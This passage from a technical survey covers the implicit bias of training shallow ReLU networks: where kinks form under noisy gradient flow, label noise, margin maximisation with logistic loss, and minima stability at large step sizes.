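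where s is the step size, λ the strength of the penalty and gᵢ a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The factor 1/β is called the temperature, and a lower temperature means less noise.

In the mean-field limit, this procedure minimises the free energy

F(ρ) = ½R(ρ) + (λ/2) E(a² + w² + b²) − H(ρ)/β

Here R is the mean squared error, E is the average over neurons, and H(ρ) = −∫ρ log ρ is the entropy, which is larger when the neurons are more spread out. If all neurons gathered at a few points, the entropy would be minus infinity, so the distribution must keep some width at any positive temperature.

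For sufficiently regular activations, Mei and colleagues proved that the noisy flow converges to the unique minimiser of F, which has the form

ρ*(a, w, b) ∝ exp(−β[Ψ(a, w, b) + (λ/2)(a² + w² + b²)])

This is a Gibbs distribution. The formula is implicit, because Ψ contains the errors, which depend on ρ*. The initial weights do not appear in it. The data, λ and β determine the function, whereas in the noiseless results described so far, different initial weights could lead to different exact fits.

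### Two quadratics that locate the kinks

Shevchenko and colleagues derive the shape of this function from its second derivative. A ReLU neuron has zero curvature except at its kink, so only neurons with b = −wx contribute to f″(x):

f″(x) = ∫ a w² ρ*(a, w, −wx) da dw

Take a point x between two neighbouring training inputs and consider the neurons that have their kink there and are active to the right. For these neurons, the expression in square brackets in the Gibbs formula equals

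(λ/2)[a² + 2aw S(x)/λ + (1 + x²)w²], where S(x) = Σ eⱼ(xⱼ − x)

and the sum runs over the training points to the right of x. This is positive for every neuron of nonzero size exactly when

Q(x) = 1 + x² − S(x)²/λ²

is positive. The density of neurons with a kink at x is then a Gaussian bell centred on zero, with a width of order 1/√(βλ). As the noise vanishes, these neurons shrink to zero and the curvature at x disappears. If Q(x) were negative over a whole interval, the density would grow without limit for larger and larger neurons, which is impossible for a probability distribution. Kinks can therefore survive only where Q is zero or very nearly so. Neurons that are active to the left give a second quadratic of the same form, with a sum over the training points to the left.

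A kink can exist only at points x where Q(x) = 0, which means |S(x)| = λ√(1 + x²). Here |S(x)| is the rate at which a change of slope at x reduces the error term, and λ√(1 + x²) is the amount that a unit change of slope at x adds to the penalty when the penalty includes the biases.

Between neighbouring inputs, S is linear in x, so Q has degree at most two. If Q opens upwards, it can touch zero at one point inside the interval. If it opens downwards, it is positive inside and can reach zero only at the two ends. Shevchenko and colleagues combine these cases for both quadratics and conclude that as the noise vanishes, the trained function approaches a piecewise-linear function with at most three kinks per interval, including those at the ends. An interval can have three kinks only if two are at the ends and one is between them. The total number of kinks is therefore at most proportional to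 the number of training points, however many neurons the network has.

The penalty strength λ can stay fixed or go to zero, provided that βλ^(7/4) still goes to infinity. The simulations show at most two kinks in an interval, but it is not known whether any data set produces three.

### What the simulations and the proof cover

In these simulations, Shevchenko and colleagues trained networks of 500 neurons on small data sets with one input. On one data set, they trained without a penalty at three temperatures, for about 50,000 passes through the data. The trained function was rather smooth at a temperature of 0.005. At 0.0001, all its bends were sharp except one, and without noise (temperature zero) it was piecewise linear. Some kinks lay between training points. The curves looked identical for networks with 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 neurons, and for different random starts.

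Decreasing the noise produced the same sharpening on another data set, with and without a penalty. With the penalty, the network no longer fitted the data exactly, which also moved the kinks. In a separate experiment without noise or a penalty, a network with 1,000 neurons produced two kinks on data that needed only one.

The theorem does not cover the simulations without a penalty, because it requires that λ not vanish too quickly. With neither noise nor a penalty, every exact fit minimises the free energy, so the Gibbs formula does not explain why different initialisations gave the same curve.

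The theorem applies to a modified ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer. Shevchenko and colleagues smooth the activation and cap both the activation and the weights, then let the smoothing disappear and the cap grow at least exponentially with β. They take the limits in a fixed order: first infinite width and vanishing steps, then infinite training time, then vanishing noise. After training time t, the known bound on the gap between a network of width n and its mean-field limit is roughly proportional to eᶜᵗ/√n, for some constant C. Keeping this bound fixed for one more unit of time requires increasing the width by a factor of e²ᶜ.

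There is no general estimate of how long training takes to approach the Gibbs distribution. At low temperatures, the time can grow exponentially with β if several separate regions have low loss. The similar results for 500 and 5,000 neurons suggest that the bounds are pessimistic, at least for small data sets.

The proof also doesn't establish whether the limit is unique. At each noise level, the trained function is close to some piecewise-linear function with few kinks, but these functions might not converge to a single function as the noise decreases. Shevchenko and colleagues expect the limits to minimise the noiseless objective, which is the squared error plus the penalty. If so, the prediction at x = 1.5 in the running example is 0 once λ also goes to zero, because the one-kink function 2(x − 1.5)₊ is the exact fit with the smallest weights when the penalty includes the biases.

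### Two points at the same height

A data set with two points, (−10, 2) and (10, 2), shows that this training may not choose the function with the fewest kinks. A flat line at height 2 fits both points without a kink. Shevchenko and colleagues compare it with the V-shaped function 0.2|x|, which also fits both points but has a kink at 0.

A network produces the V if half of its neurons have the parameters (a, w, b) = (√0.4, √0.4, 0) and the other half have (√0.4, −√0.4, 0). At x = 10, half of the neurons output 0.4 × 10 = 4 and the rest output 0, so the average is 2, as required. Every neuron has a² + w² + b² = 0.8, so the penalty is (λ/2) × 0.8 = 0.4λ. Shevchenko and colleagues print 2/5 instead of 4/5 for the average of a² + w² + b², and therefore a penalty of λ/5 instead of 2λ/5, but this does not affect their conclusion.

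For the flat line, every neuron can have a = b = √2 and w = 0. Then a² + b² = 4, and the penalty is 2λ, five times the V's. The V's penalty is smaller because its neurons multiply their weights by an input of size 10, whereas the flat line's height must come from the biases.

Other functions that are straight between the two points cannot do much better than the flat line. At x = 0, a neuron outputs a(b)₊, and a² + b² is at least twice the absolute value of this output. The average of a² + w² + b² is therefore at least 2|f(0)|. The function could save some of the penalty by passing below the labels, but the error then grows. If it misses both labels by ε, the free energy without noise is at least

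½ε² + λ|2 + ε|

For λ up to 1, this is smallest at ε = −λ, where it equals 2λ − λ²/2 and is therefore at least 1.5λ. Missing the two labels by different amounts only increases the error. So the objective is at least 1.5λ for every function without a kink between the points, compared with 0.4λ for the V. Shevchenko and colleagues show that a straight function also has a higher objective than the V when the noise is small but not zero. With the corrected value for the V, the objective in the limit of vanishing noise is at most 0.4λ for the V and at least 0.875λ for a straight function.

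The V is very close to the best function but not quite equal to it. Solving for the noiseless minimiser gives the two quadratics (10x + 1)²/101 and (10x − 1)²/101, which touch zero at x = −0.1 and x = 0.1. As λ goes to zero, the minimiser becomes

f(x) = (2/101)[(10x + 1)₊ + (1 − 10x)₊]

This is a V with a flat bottom, 0.2 wide and at a height of about 0.04. Its objective value is 0.398λ, only half a percent lower than the V's. So the best function has two kinks where none is necessary.

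Shevchenko and colleagues trained 500 neurons on the two points without noise or penalty, and the learned function closely resembled the V. The way neurons align when training starts from very small weights can explain this. A neuron that is active only at x = 10 turns towards the vector (10, 1), which puts its kink at −0.1, and a neuron active only at x = −10 turns towards (−10, 1), which puts its kink at 0.1. As these two groups grow to fit the labels, they produce exactly the function above. The rule of Williams and colleagues is consistent with this result, because both predictions start too low and neither training point attracts neurons with positive output weights.

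The result depends on where the data lie. To fit the points (−1, 2) and (1, 2), the V must have slopes of −2 and 2, which gives it a penalty of 4λ, twice that of the flat line. If the biases were not penalized, the flat line would have zero penalty wherever the points were.

### Noise in the labels

Noise can also enter through the labels. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, add a new random number with mean zero to the label at every SGD step. For smooth models, they prove that once training has reached an exact fit, it slowly moves along the set of exact fits so as to reduce

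reg(θ) = (1/M) Σⱼ ‖∇f(xⱼ)‖²

*Doubly Stochastic Models* (2023) derives a penalty of the same form for general networks.

A model with two parameters, f = uv, and the label 1 shows how this works. The squared length of its gradient is u² + v², which among exact fits is smallest when u and v are equal in size. If e is the error after adding the noise, an SGD step with step size η changes u to u − ηev and v to v − ηeu. Multiplying out gives

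new (u² − v²) = (1 − η²e²) × old (u² − v²)

Without label noise, the error e goes to zero and much of the initial imbalance between u and v remains. Label noise keeps e from staying at zero, so the imbalance continues to shrink. For η = 0.01 and noise of standard deviation 1, the imbalance falls by a factor of about 2.7 every 10,000 steps, while the model fits the label within a few hundred steps. In a ReLU network, label noise also changes a² − w² − b², which gradient flow would preserve.

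In the kernel regime, the gradient does not depend on the parameters, so this process has nothing to reduce. Accordingly, Blanc and colleagues find no such effect in ReLU networks with only one trainable layer.

The theorem for smooth models is local. Over about η^(−1.6) steps, the parameters move a distance of order η^(0.4). With η = 0.0001, this is about 2.5 million steps and a distance of roughly 0.025, up to a constant factor. The theorem therefore gives the direction in which the parameters move, but not where they end up.

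For ReLU networks with one input, Blanc and colleagues analyse the penalty directly. They add a free linear term, or skip connection, and treat the derivative of ReLU at its kink as zero. If an exact fit switches between bending upwards and bending downwards more often than the data require, a small change of the parameters lowers the penalty without changing any training prediction. They prove this by adjusting two neurons with opposite bends so that the changes cancel in the training predictions and the neurons' outputs become smaller.

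This result minimises only the number of switches between upward and downward bends, although Shevchenko and colleagues describe it as giving the fewest kinks needed to fit the data. In the running example, the linear spline, the one-kink function, the parabola between two lines, the natural cubic spline and the dipping fit all bend only upwards, so the theorem does not exclude any of them.

The penalty itself is more selective. A neuron that is active at a single training input x and outputs o there adds at least 2|o|√(1 + x²) to the sum of squared gradients. With the skip connection, the network can write the linear spline as

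f(x) = (x − 1) + (1 − x)₊ + (x − 2)₊

One neuron is active only at x = 0 and adds 2, and the other is active only at x = 3 and adds 2√10, for a total of about 8.3. The best way to write the one-kink function uses one neuron that is active at x = 0 and x = 1 and adds 2√30, or about 11.0. No exact fit has a total below 8.3. The linear spline shares this minimum with other functions, including the dipping fit, because moving a kink within the first or last gap can leave the outputs at all training points unchanged. All these functions are straight between x = 1 and x = 2, so they predict 0.5 at x = 1.5.

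In Blanc and colleagues' experiments, label noise made the trained functions much simpler. On a set of 12 points, ordinary SGD produced clearly different curves from five random starts, while SGD with label noise produced simple fits from all ten of its random starts. In one pair of runs, the curve's length was about 5.2 without label noise and 4.3 with it. The run with label noise first reached near-zero training error and then took much longer to simplify.

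### Why the kinks end up in different places

The studies differ in what determines which exact fit training reaches. Williams and colleagues use neither noise nor a penalty, so the initial weights have a lasting effect, and kinks move towards training points only while the errors there are large enough. In Shevchenko and colleagues' theorem, noise acts on every parameter and removes the effect of the initial weights. As the temperature falls, the penalty determines the function, and because it includes the biases, it favours kinks near x = 0. In Blanc and colleagues' experiments, label noise affects a neuron only through the training points where it is active, so the noise can leave the exact position of a kink undetermined.

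The skip connection also matters because it can represent the flat line through (−10, 2) and (10, 2) without any hidden neuron. Minimizing the penalty of Blanc and colleagues therefore gives that line between the two points. The network of Shevchenko and colleagues has to build the same line from biases, which makes the penalty lower for a function with two kinks than for one with none.

| Training | Fit to (−10, 2) and (10, 2) | Prediction at 1.5 for the four points |
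|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow from very small weights | Kinks at −0.1 and 0.1 | 0 |
| Vanishing noise, then vanishing penalty on all weights | Kinks at −0.1 and 0.1 | 0 |
| Label noise with a skip connection | No kinks between the points | 0.5 |

The second row assumes that the limit is the noiseless minimiser, and the third that training reaches the lowest value of the penalty.

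## Classification, margins and the number of regions

With the squared loss, training can stop once the predictions match the labels, but classification with the usual logistic loss has no such end point. The labels yⱼ are +1 or −1, and the sign of f(x) is the predicted class. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−q)), where q = y f(x) is the margin of a training point and is positive when the prediction is correct. The loss is 0.31 at q = 1, 0.13 at q = 2 and 0.00005 at q = 10, but it never reaches zero. A network that classifies every training point correctly can therefore always lower its loss by scaling up its output. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) explains that, for linear models, no finite weights then minimise the loss, so the weights grow without bound while their direction converges.

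Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved the first result of this kind in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. When a linear function can separate the data, gradient descent on a linear classifier converges to the direction with the largest margin, which is the direction that maximizes the smallest q for weights of a given length. This happens because the weights keep growing during training. If two points have margins of 1 and 2, their losses differ by a factor of about 2.5. After the output grows tenfold, they differ by a factor of about 22,000, so nearly all of the gradient comes from the point with the smaller margin.

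### Margins in homogeneous networks

A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its parameters θ by a positive number c multiplies its output by cᴸ. A ReLU network with one hidden layer and no output bias is homogeneous of order 2, because each neuron aᵢ(wᵢx + bᵢ)₊ is a product of two factors that both scale with c. Skip connections and biases after the first hidden layer break this property. For a homogeneous network, the normalised margin is the smallest yⱼ f(xⱼ) divided by ‖θ‖ᴸ. This margin depends only on the direction of θ.

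Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, start from a moment when the logistic losses add up to less than log 2, which guarantees that the network classifies every training point correctly. They prove that gradient flow then drives the loss to zero. A smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases, and it rises whenever the direction of the parameters turns. Any direction that the parameters keep returning to satisfies, after rescaling, the first-order optimality conditions of the problem

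minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yⱼ f(xⱼ) ≥ 1 for every training point.

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, and a point that satisfies them is a KKT point. The problem is equivalent to maximising the normalised margin.

Lyu and Li's proof did not rule out that the direction of the weights could circle forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled this out by showing that its path has finite length. Both results hold for any width and initial weights, provided training reaches the required loss. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, extended the theory to nearly homogeneous networks, including some with residual connections, for the exponential loss e^(−q).

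However, a KKT point need not have the largest margin. *On the Effective Number of Linear Regions in Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Safran, Vardi and Lee, 2022) gives an example with two points, x = −4 and x = 4, both labelled +1. One neuron starts with w = 0 and a = b = 1, and a second starts with all its parameters at zero. The second neuron never moves, so the network remains a constant function, which needs a squared norm of 2 to output 1. The V-shaped function |x|/4 also outputs 1 at both points, but with a squared norm of 1. The constant function that gradient flow reaches therefore has half the normalised margin of the V-shaped one, although it is simpler because it has no kink.

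### The largest margin at infinite width

Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, show when gradient flow reaches the largest margin. They follow the distribution of neurons in the mean-field limit and measure functions by the variation norm, which adds up the sizes of the neurons' contributions. Like a sum of absolute values, this norm favours functions that need few neurons. With one input, it is proportional to the representation cost with penalised biases. They prove that the trained function, suitably rescaled, has the largest margin among functions of variation norm at most 1.

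The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The initial neurons cover every direction in parameter space.
- The normalised distribution of neurons converges, and so do the relative weights of the training points in the gradient. Chizat and Bach assume this and leave the proof open.
- Each neuron's output is a smooth enough function of its parameters. Squared ReLU satisfies this condition, but ReLU does not.

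A separate theorem for ReLU replaces the finite training set with a continuous distribution of inputs and needs even stronger convergence assumptions. If the main theorem held for ReLU with a finite training set and one-dimensional inputs, and the data met the conditions set by Drabik and colleagues, the trained function would be, up to scale, the sparsest classifier they identify.

Ji and Telgarsky prove a version for squared ReLU networks of finite width. If at some moment all neurons are within ε of their final directions, and every direction still has a neuron within ε of it, then the final margin is within 4ε of the best possible one. The number of neurons needed to cover all directions this way grows exponentially with the input dimension.

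Chizat and Bach's experiments with 1,000 ReLU neurons agree with the theory. On data with two inputs, training both layers gave a piecewise-linear boundary between the classes, whereas training only the output layer gave a smooth one. In one run with very large initial weights, the network first approached the largest-margin classifier for its neural tangent kernel and later the one for the variation norm. With the logistic loss, the kernel regime can therefore be temporary, because the weights eventually outgrow their initial values.

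### A bound on the number of linear regions

Safran and colleagues turn the margin theory into a statement about linear regions. Their inputs are random numbers between −R and R, with a probability density of at most C. The labels are the signs of a target network with r neurons, so they change at most r times along the line, and there is no label noise. Let Δ be the length of the shortest interval on which the label stays the same. The trained network has n neurons, N training points and no constant added to its output. All its initial parameters are normal random numbers, with standard deviation σ_h for the input weights and biases and σ_o for the output weights. For a permitted failure probability δ, the requirements are

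n ≥ 6144 R⁴ log(48r/δ)/Δ

σ_h ≥ 8400 N² C R^3.5 √(rn)/(δΔ)

σ_o ≤ 1/(4nRσ_h log(12n/δ))

If N is also large enough for the generalisation bound below, then with probability at least 1 − δ, gradient flow reaches zero loss and converges in direction to a network with at most 32r + 67 linear regions.

The required width does not depend on the number of training points, which is unusual for such theorems, but the constants are far from practical. For inputs spread evenly over [−1, 1], three evenly spaced label changes and δ = 0.1, the theorem requires about 89,000 neurons. With 1,000 training points, σ_h must be at least about 4 × 10¹³ and σ_o at most about 4 × 10⁻²¹. The bound allows 163 regions, although three are enough to produce three label changes.

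Some excess width is necessary. With this kind of initialisation, each neuron has a one-quarter probability of starting with its kink outside [−1, 1] and being inactive on the whole interval, in which case training never changes it. Safran and colleagues construct a target for which a network with 1.3r neurons has a probability of at least one quarter of failing to reach a low loss, however much data it has.

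### How the proof counts kinks

The proof begins in the kernel regime. The large input weights and biases keep the kinks almost fixed, and the width ensures that each interval with a constant label contains at least three kinks. Safran and colleagues show that the parameters can then always move in a direction that lowers the loss at a guaranteed rate. The average loss falls to 1/(2N) before the kinks have moved far, and the network's output then has the correct sign on every training point.

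From there, the theorems of Lyu and Li and of Ji and Telgarsky guarantee convergence to a KKT point, whatever the initialisation. Safran and colleagues state the threshold for this step as an average loss of 1/N, which is too high for the logistic loss. The correct value is (log 2)/N, as given in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2021). The main theorem is unaffected because 1/(2N) is below both values.

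The KKT conditions restrict where kinks can be. Every neuron of the limiting network satisfies

(wᵢ, bᵢ) = aᵢ Σⱼ μⱼ yⱼ (xⱼ, 1)

where the μⱼ are nonnegative numbers shared by all neurons. The sum runs over the training points at which the neuron is active and the margin is exactly 1, and a point exactly at the kink may count in part. The factor aᵢ does not affect the position of the kink, so the kink depends only on the points in the sum. Two neurons that are active to the right and have their kinks between the same two neighbouring margin-1 points have the same sum and therefore the same kink. The same holds for neurons active to the left, so there are at most two kinks between these points.

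This still allows more kinks as the data set grows, so the proof also needs a limit for each run of equal labels. Consider a run of positive labels on one side of zero. Suppose two neurons with negative output weights are active to the right and have kinks at x < x′ within the run. The second neuron's sum, Σⱼ μⱼ yⱼ (xⱼx′ + 1), is zero at its kink x′. The first neuron's sum at x′ contains the same terms plus nonnegative terms from the positive points between the two kinks, so it cannot be negative. But the first neuron is active at x′ and has a negative output weight, so its sum would have to be negative there. This contradiction shows that the run contains at most one such kink, and a similar argument gives the same limit for neurons active to the left. The function can therefore bend downwards at no more than two places in the run.

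The function equals 1 at both ends of each gap between neighbouring margin-1 points in the run. It can leave this value within a gap only if it bends downwards there or close by, so it leaves 1 in at most seven gaps and is flat in the others. These gaps contain at most 30 kinks per run. With r label changes, and one run possibly split at zero, there are at most r + 2 runs. Adding the kinks outside the runs gives at most 30(r + 2) + 2(r + 3) = 32r + 66 kinks, and so at most 32r + 67 regions.

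Safran and colleagues chose a simple proof over a tight bound. Drabik and colleagues lower the bound to r for global minimisers of the norm, under their conditions on the data. Under the same conditions, the lower bound of r also holds for every KKT point if the network has a free linear term. However, the linear term breaks homogeneity, so Lyu and Li's theorem does not guarantee that gradient flow reaches a KKT point.

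The region count also limits the error on new data. A function with at most 32r + 67 linear pieces has at most O(r) sign changes, which limits the labellings it can produce. Once training has reached the required loss, O((r log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε) training points are enough for the error rate to be at most ε with probability 1 − δ. This number does not depend on the network's width or on Δ.

### Two kinds of separable data

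With several inputs, two studies identify the limiting function exactly for special data. Phuong and Lampert (2021), in *The Inductive Bias of ReLU Networks on Orthogonally Separable Data*, assume that inputs with the same label have positive inner products and inputs with different labels have inner products of zero or less. Their two-layer network has no biases and starts from very small weights. Early alignment then leaves two groups of active neurons, one for each class. Each group soon behaves like a linear network trained only on its own class, and the rescaled output converges to

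f(x) = u (w₊ · x)₊ − z (w₋ · x)₊

with constants u, z ≥ 0. Here w₊ is the shortest vector whose inner product with every positive example is at least 1, and w₋ is the same for the negative examples. This function has at most four linear regions at any width. In a test with 100 neurons and 500 examples in 20 dimensions, the trained input weights had only two significant independent directions, and most neurons had a correlation above 0.9 with the predicted ones.

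The condition on the data is strict. Adding biases raises every inner product between inputs by 1 (*Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, 2025), so inputs with different labels must have an inner product of −1 or less to meet it. For one-dimensional inputs, all positive examples must then lie on one side of zero and all negative examples on the other, so the label changes only once.

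Lyu and colleagues study linearly separable data that are symmetric, meaning that −x is in the training set with the opposite label whenever x is. Their networks have no biases and use Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a constant between 0 and 1 instead of setting them to zero. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2^(−(n−1)) for n neurons, gradient flow from small enough initial weights converges to the linear classifier with the largest margin.

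When the data are symmetric, a linear function achieves the largest normalised margin. Adding to each neuron a copy with all its signs reversed does not lower the margin, and each pair's outputs sum to a linear function because φ(z) − φ(−z) = (1 + α)z for Leaky ReLU φ. Symmetric data can still have nonlinear KKT points with smaller margins, so proving that training reaches the linear solution requires following it from the start.

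Adding three points to any linearly separable data set can stop gradient flow from finding the largest margin. Lyu and colleagues add one positive example far from the boundary and two close to it, far out on opposite sides. Gradient flow from small weights then converges with high probability to a single Leaky ReLU neuron, which has a straight boundary, even though a nonlinear function has a larger normalised margin. The distant point aligns the neurons early in training, before the points near the boundary have much influence. The simple function therefore results from the small initial weights rather than from a preference for large margins, which would have led to a more complicated function.

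### Finite training, noisy labels and several inputs

The region bound applies to a limit that training approaches extremely slowly. For two-layer networks, Lyu and Li prove that the norm of the weights grows like √(log t), so a norm reached at time 10³ may not double until time 10¹². The large initial weights used by Safran and colleagues make the approach much slower. Because aᵢ² − wᵢ² − bᵢ² stays constant, the initial input weights and biases only become negligible once other weights have grown larger than them, which takes time exponential in the square of the initial size of the input weights and biases. Until then, the network may have far more than 32r + 67 regions.

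In experiments, predictions and margins also change long after the training error reaches zero. Ji and Telgarsky trained a squared ReLU network with 10,000 neurons on two-dimensional data, and its predictions kept changing after it had classified every point correctly. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on images of handwritten digits. With a constant step size, the normalised margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data and still rising. Increasing the step size as the loss fell raised it to about 0.0012. Their theorem for gradient descent with finite steps requires smooth activations, so it does not cover ReLU. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) analyses large steps with ReLU, but only for a data set of three points.

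Label noise makes the bound useless even in the limit. Suppose 1,000 points on a line all have the same true label, and each observed label is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Neighbouring labels then differ with probability 0.18, which gives about 180 label changes, so a network that fits all the observed labels needs about 180 regions. The bound allows more than 5,800, while the linear spline through the same points has at most 999.

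The proof also depends on the order of points along a line, and no comparable bound is known for general classification data with several input variables. Liang and colleagues bound the number of regions for several input variables, but for regression with noisy SGD and weight decay.

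## How large step sizes limit the learned function

Unlike gradient flow, gradient descent with a finite step size η cannot settle at some exact fits, because its steps overshoot them. In *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021) used this to bound the learned function. The bound holds for any initial weights and becomes stricter as η grows.

### Why sharp minima repel gradient descent

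Suppose the loss has a single parameter θ and equals ½hθ². One step of gradient descent with step size η changes θ to (1 − ηh)θ. If η = 0.1 and h = 15, each step multiplies θ by −0.5, so θ jumps across the minimum but still approaches it. If h = 25, each step multiplies θ by −1.5, and θ moves away. The boundary between these two cases is h = 2/η, which is 20 here.

Near a smooth minimum, a loss with many parameters is approximately quadratic. Gradient descent on a quadratic acts independently along each eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. With step size η, it can therefore settle only at a minimum where the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is at most 2/η. Such a minimum is called linearly stable.

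SGD must satisfy the same condition as gradient descent at every batch size, because its average step is a gradient descent step. *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) shows that reducing the batch size can make this condition stricter but never looser, and that at moderate batch sizes it is almost the same as for gradient descent.

In practice, the sharpness often rises during training until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) named this behaviour the edge of stability.

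### The sharpness of one neuron

The network f(x) = c + a(wx + b)₊, with w > 0 and a kink at t, is trained on N points, and the loss is half the mean squared error. At an exact fit all errors are zero, so the Hessian is the average of ∇f(xⱼ)∇f(xⱼ)ᵀ. The curvature along a unit vector v is therefore the mean of (v · ∇f(xⱼ))², which is at least the square of the mean of v · ∇f(xⱼ). When v points along the average gradient, this lower bound is the squared length of the average gradient, so the sharpness is at least that large.

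Let p be the share of training points to the right of t, m their average distance from t, and μ their average position. The average derivatives with respect to c, a, w and b are 1, wpm, apμ and ap. Hence

sharpness ≥ 1 + w²p²m² + a²p²(1 + μ²) ≥ 1 + 2|aw| p²m√(1 + μ²)

The last step uses the inequality that also turns squared weights into slope changes. Since |aw| is the change of slope at the kink, rescaling the neuron cannot push the sharpness below this value. Stability requires a sharpness of at most 2/η, so

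|aw| p²m√(1 + μ²) ≤ 1/η − 1/2

The function 2(x − 1.5)₊ fits the running example (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3) with one kink. For this fit, p = 0.5, m = 1 and μ = 2.5, so the sharpness is at least 3.7. Gradient descent therefore cannot settle at this one-neuron network if the step size η exceeds 0.54.

### The bound for one input

With more neurons, each adds its own term to the squared length of the average gradient. If a neuron is active to the left of its kink, its term depends on the training points there. The function alone is not enough to tell whether a kink came from a neuron active to its left or to its right, so Mulayoff and colleagues use the smaller of the two weights.

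Their theorem considers a function f that fits the data exactly, has no kink at a training point, and is linearly stable for at least one choice of the network's parameters. It states that

∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − 1/2

where g(x) = min{g⁻(x), g⁺(x)} between the smallest and the largest training input, g(x) = 0 elsewhere, and

g⁻(x) = P(X < x)² E[x − X | X < x] √(1 + E[X | X < x]²)

g⁺(x) = P(X > x)² E[X − x | X > x] √(1 + E[X | X > x]²)

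Here X is a training input picked at random. For a piecewise-linear function, the integral is the sum of the absolute slope changes, each multiplied by the value of g at its kink. Penalizing the size of the weights but not the biases amounts to penalizing the same sum without the factor g.

The factor g is much smaller near the edge of the data than at the center, and it is zero outside the data. For inputs spread evenly over [−1, 1], g is about 0.14 at x = 0 and 0.00017 at x = 0.9, so a change of slope at 0.9 gets about 1/800 the weight of the same change at 0. A neuron that switches on at 0.9 is active at only 5 percent of the training points, and its output there is small. Changing its parameters therefore barely affects the loss, so the loss has little curvature in those directions.

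The assumption about kinks at training points matters because the smoothest exact fits tend to have kinks there. Mulayoff and colleagues prove a second theorem for this case, which requires a somewhat stronger form of stability and adds a term to the right-hand side. This term is small only if the number of neurons exceeds the number of kinks by much less than N. With 1,000 neurons, 10 kinks and 100 training points, the term is at least 29, so the second theorem is of little use for very wide networks.

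Mulayoff and colleagues trained networks from the same initial weights with different step sizes. A very small step size gave a function with large changes in slope, though not where g was large. A medium step size gave a much smoother function, especially in the middle of the data. With a large step size, the function was flat in the middle and bent strongly outside the data. The sharpness at the end of training was almost exactly 2/η. In another run, they tripled the step size when gradient descent was already close to a minimum. The loss jumped, and training ended at a different, smoother fit.

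### A small total does not mean few kinks

The theorem limits a weighted total of slope changes but does not directly limit the number of kinks. Where g is roughly constant, spreading a bend over many kinks hardly changes this total. The table applies the bound to the five fits from the introduction, with the kinks at x = 1 and x = 2 moved very slightly outwards to meet the theorem's assumption. A network would approximate the two smooth fits with many small kinks.

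| Fit | Weighted slope change | Largest step size the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| Linear spline | 0.26 | 1.32 |
| Dipping fit | 0.26 | 1.32 |
| Natural cubic spline | 0.44 | 1.07 |
| Parabola between two lines | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 2(x − 1.5)₊ | 0.56 | 0.94 |

The function with the fewest kinks has the lowest step-size limit because its only kink lies in the middle of the data. The dipping fit has the same limit as the linear spline, although its unweighted slope change is 3 rather than 2. The bound is only a necessary condition, so the true limit can be lower, as it is for the one-neuron version of 2(x − 1.5)₊.

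In *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 100 neurons on 30 noisy points from a tent-shaped function. As the step size grew, more neurons became identical on the data, and the fitted function had fewer kinks. At large step sizes, most kinks had left the range of the data, one of them to below x = −800. The weight g is zero outside that range, so the theorem allows training to reach a simple function this way but does not show that it must.

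### Noisy labels

If the labels are noisy, a large step size can prevent an exact fit. Qiao and colleagues consider N evenly spaced inputs whose labels are pure noise with standard deviation σ. Neighbouring labels differ by about σ over a distance of order 1/N, so the slopes of an exact fit are of order σN and change at about N places. With high probability, every exact fit therefore has a weighted slope change of order σN². For a fixed noise level, gradient descent can settle at an exact fit only if the step size η is at most of order 1/N², however wide the network is.

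The bound therefore has to cover functions that miss some labels. When the errors are not zero, the Hessian has a second part, which can lower the sharpness. Qiao and colleagues bound this part and obtain

∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − 1/2 + x_max √(2L)

where L is the training loss and all inputs lie between −x_max and x_max, with x_max at least 1. The inequality holds wherever the loss is twice differentiable and the sharpness is at most 2/η, even if training has not converged.

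This gives an error rate for the part of the data range where g stays above a positive constant. For evenly distributed inputs, that can be the middle two-thirds. On this part, the mean squared difference between the trained and the true function at the training inputs is at most of order

(σ²/N)^(4/5) (x_max/η + σx_max²)^(2/5)

up to logarithmic factors. The theorem requires four further conditions:

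- The sharpness is at most 2/η.
- The trained function fits the noisy labels at least as well as the true function does, both overall and on this part of the range.
- The parameters stay bounded.
- The true function's total change of slope is at most of order 1/η + σx_max.

Apart from logarithmic factors, no method can improve on the rate N^(−4/5) for functions with a bounded total change of slope. Networks in the kernel regime cannot do better than N^(−2/3) in the worst case. For N = 1,000, the two rates are about 0.004 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

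Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) include the edges of the data, which are harder to handle, in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*. They prove that, for functions with a bounded weighted slope change, every method has a worst-case error of at least order N^(−1/2).

These results depend on the squared loss. With the logistic loss, the curvature shrinks as the predictions become more confident. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, construct networks that fit any labels at N evenly spaced points with margin γ and whose sharpness is at most of order (N²γ + 1)e^(−γ). For N = 100 and γ = 20, this is about 0.0004, so even a very large step size does not rule out memorising the noise.

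### Several inputs

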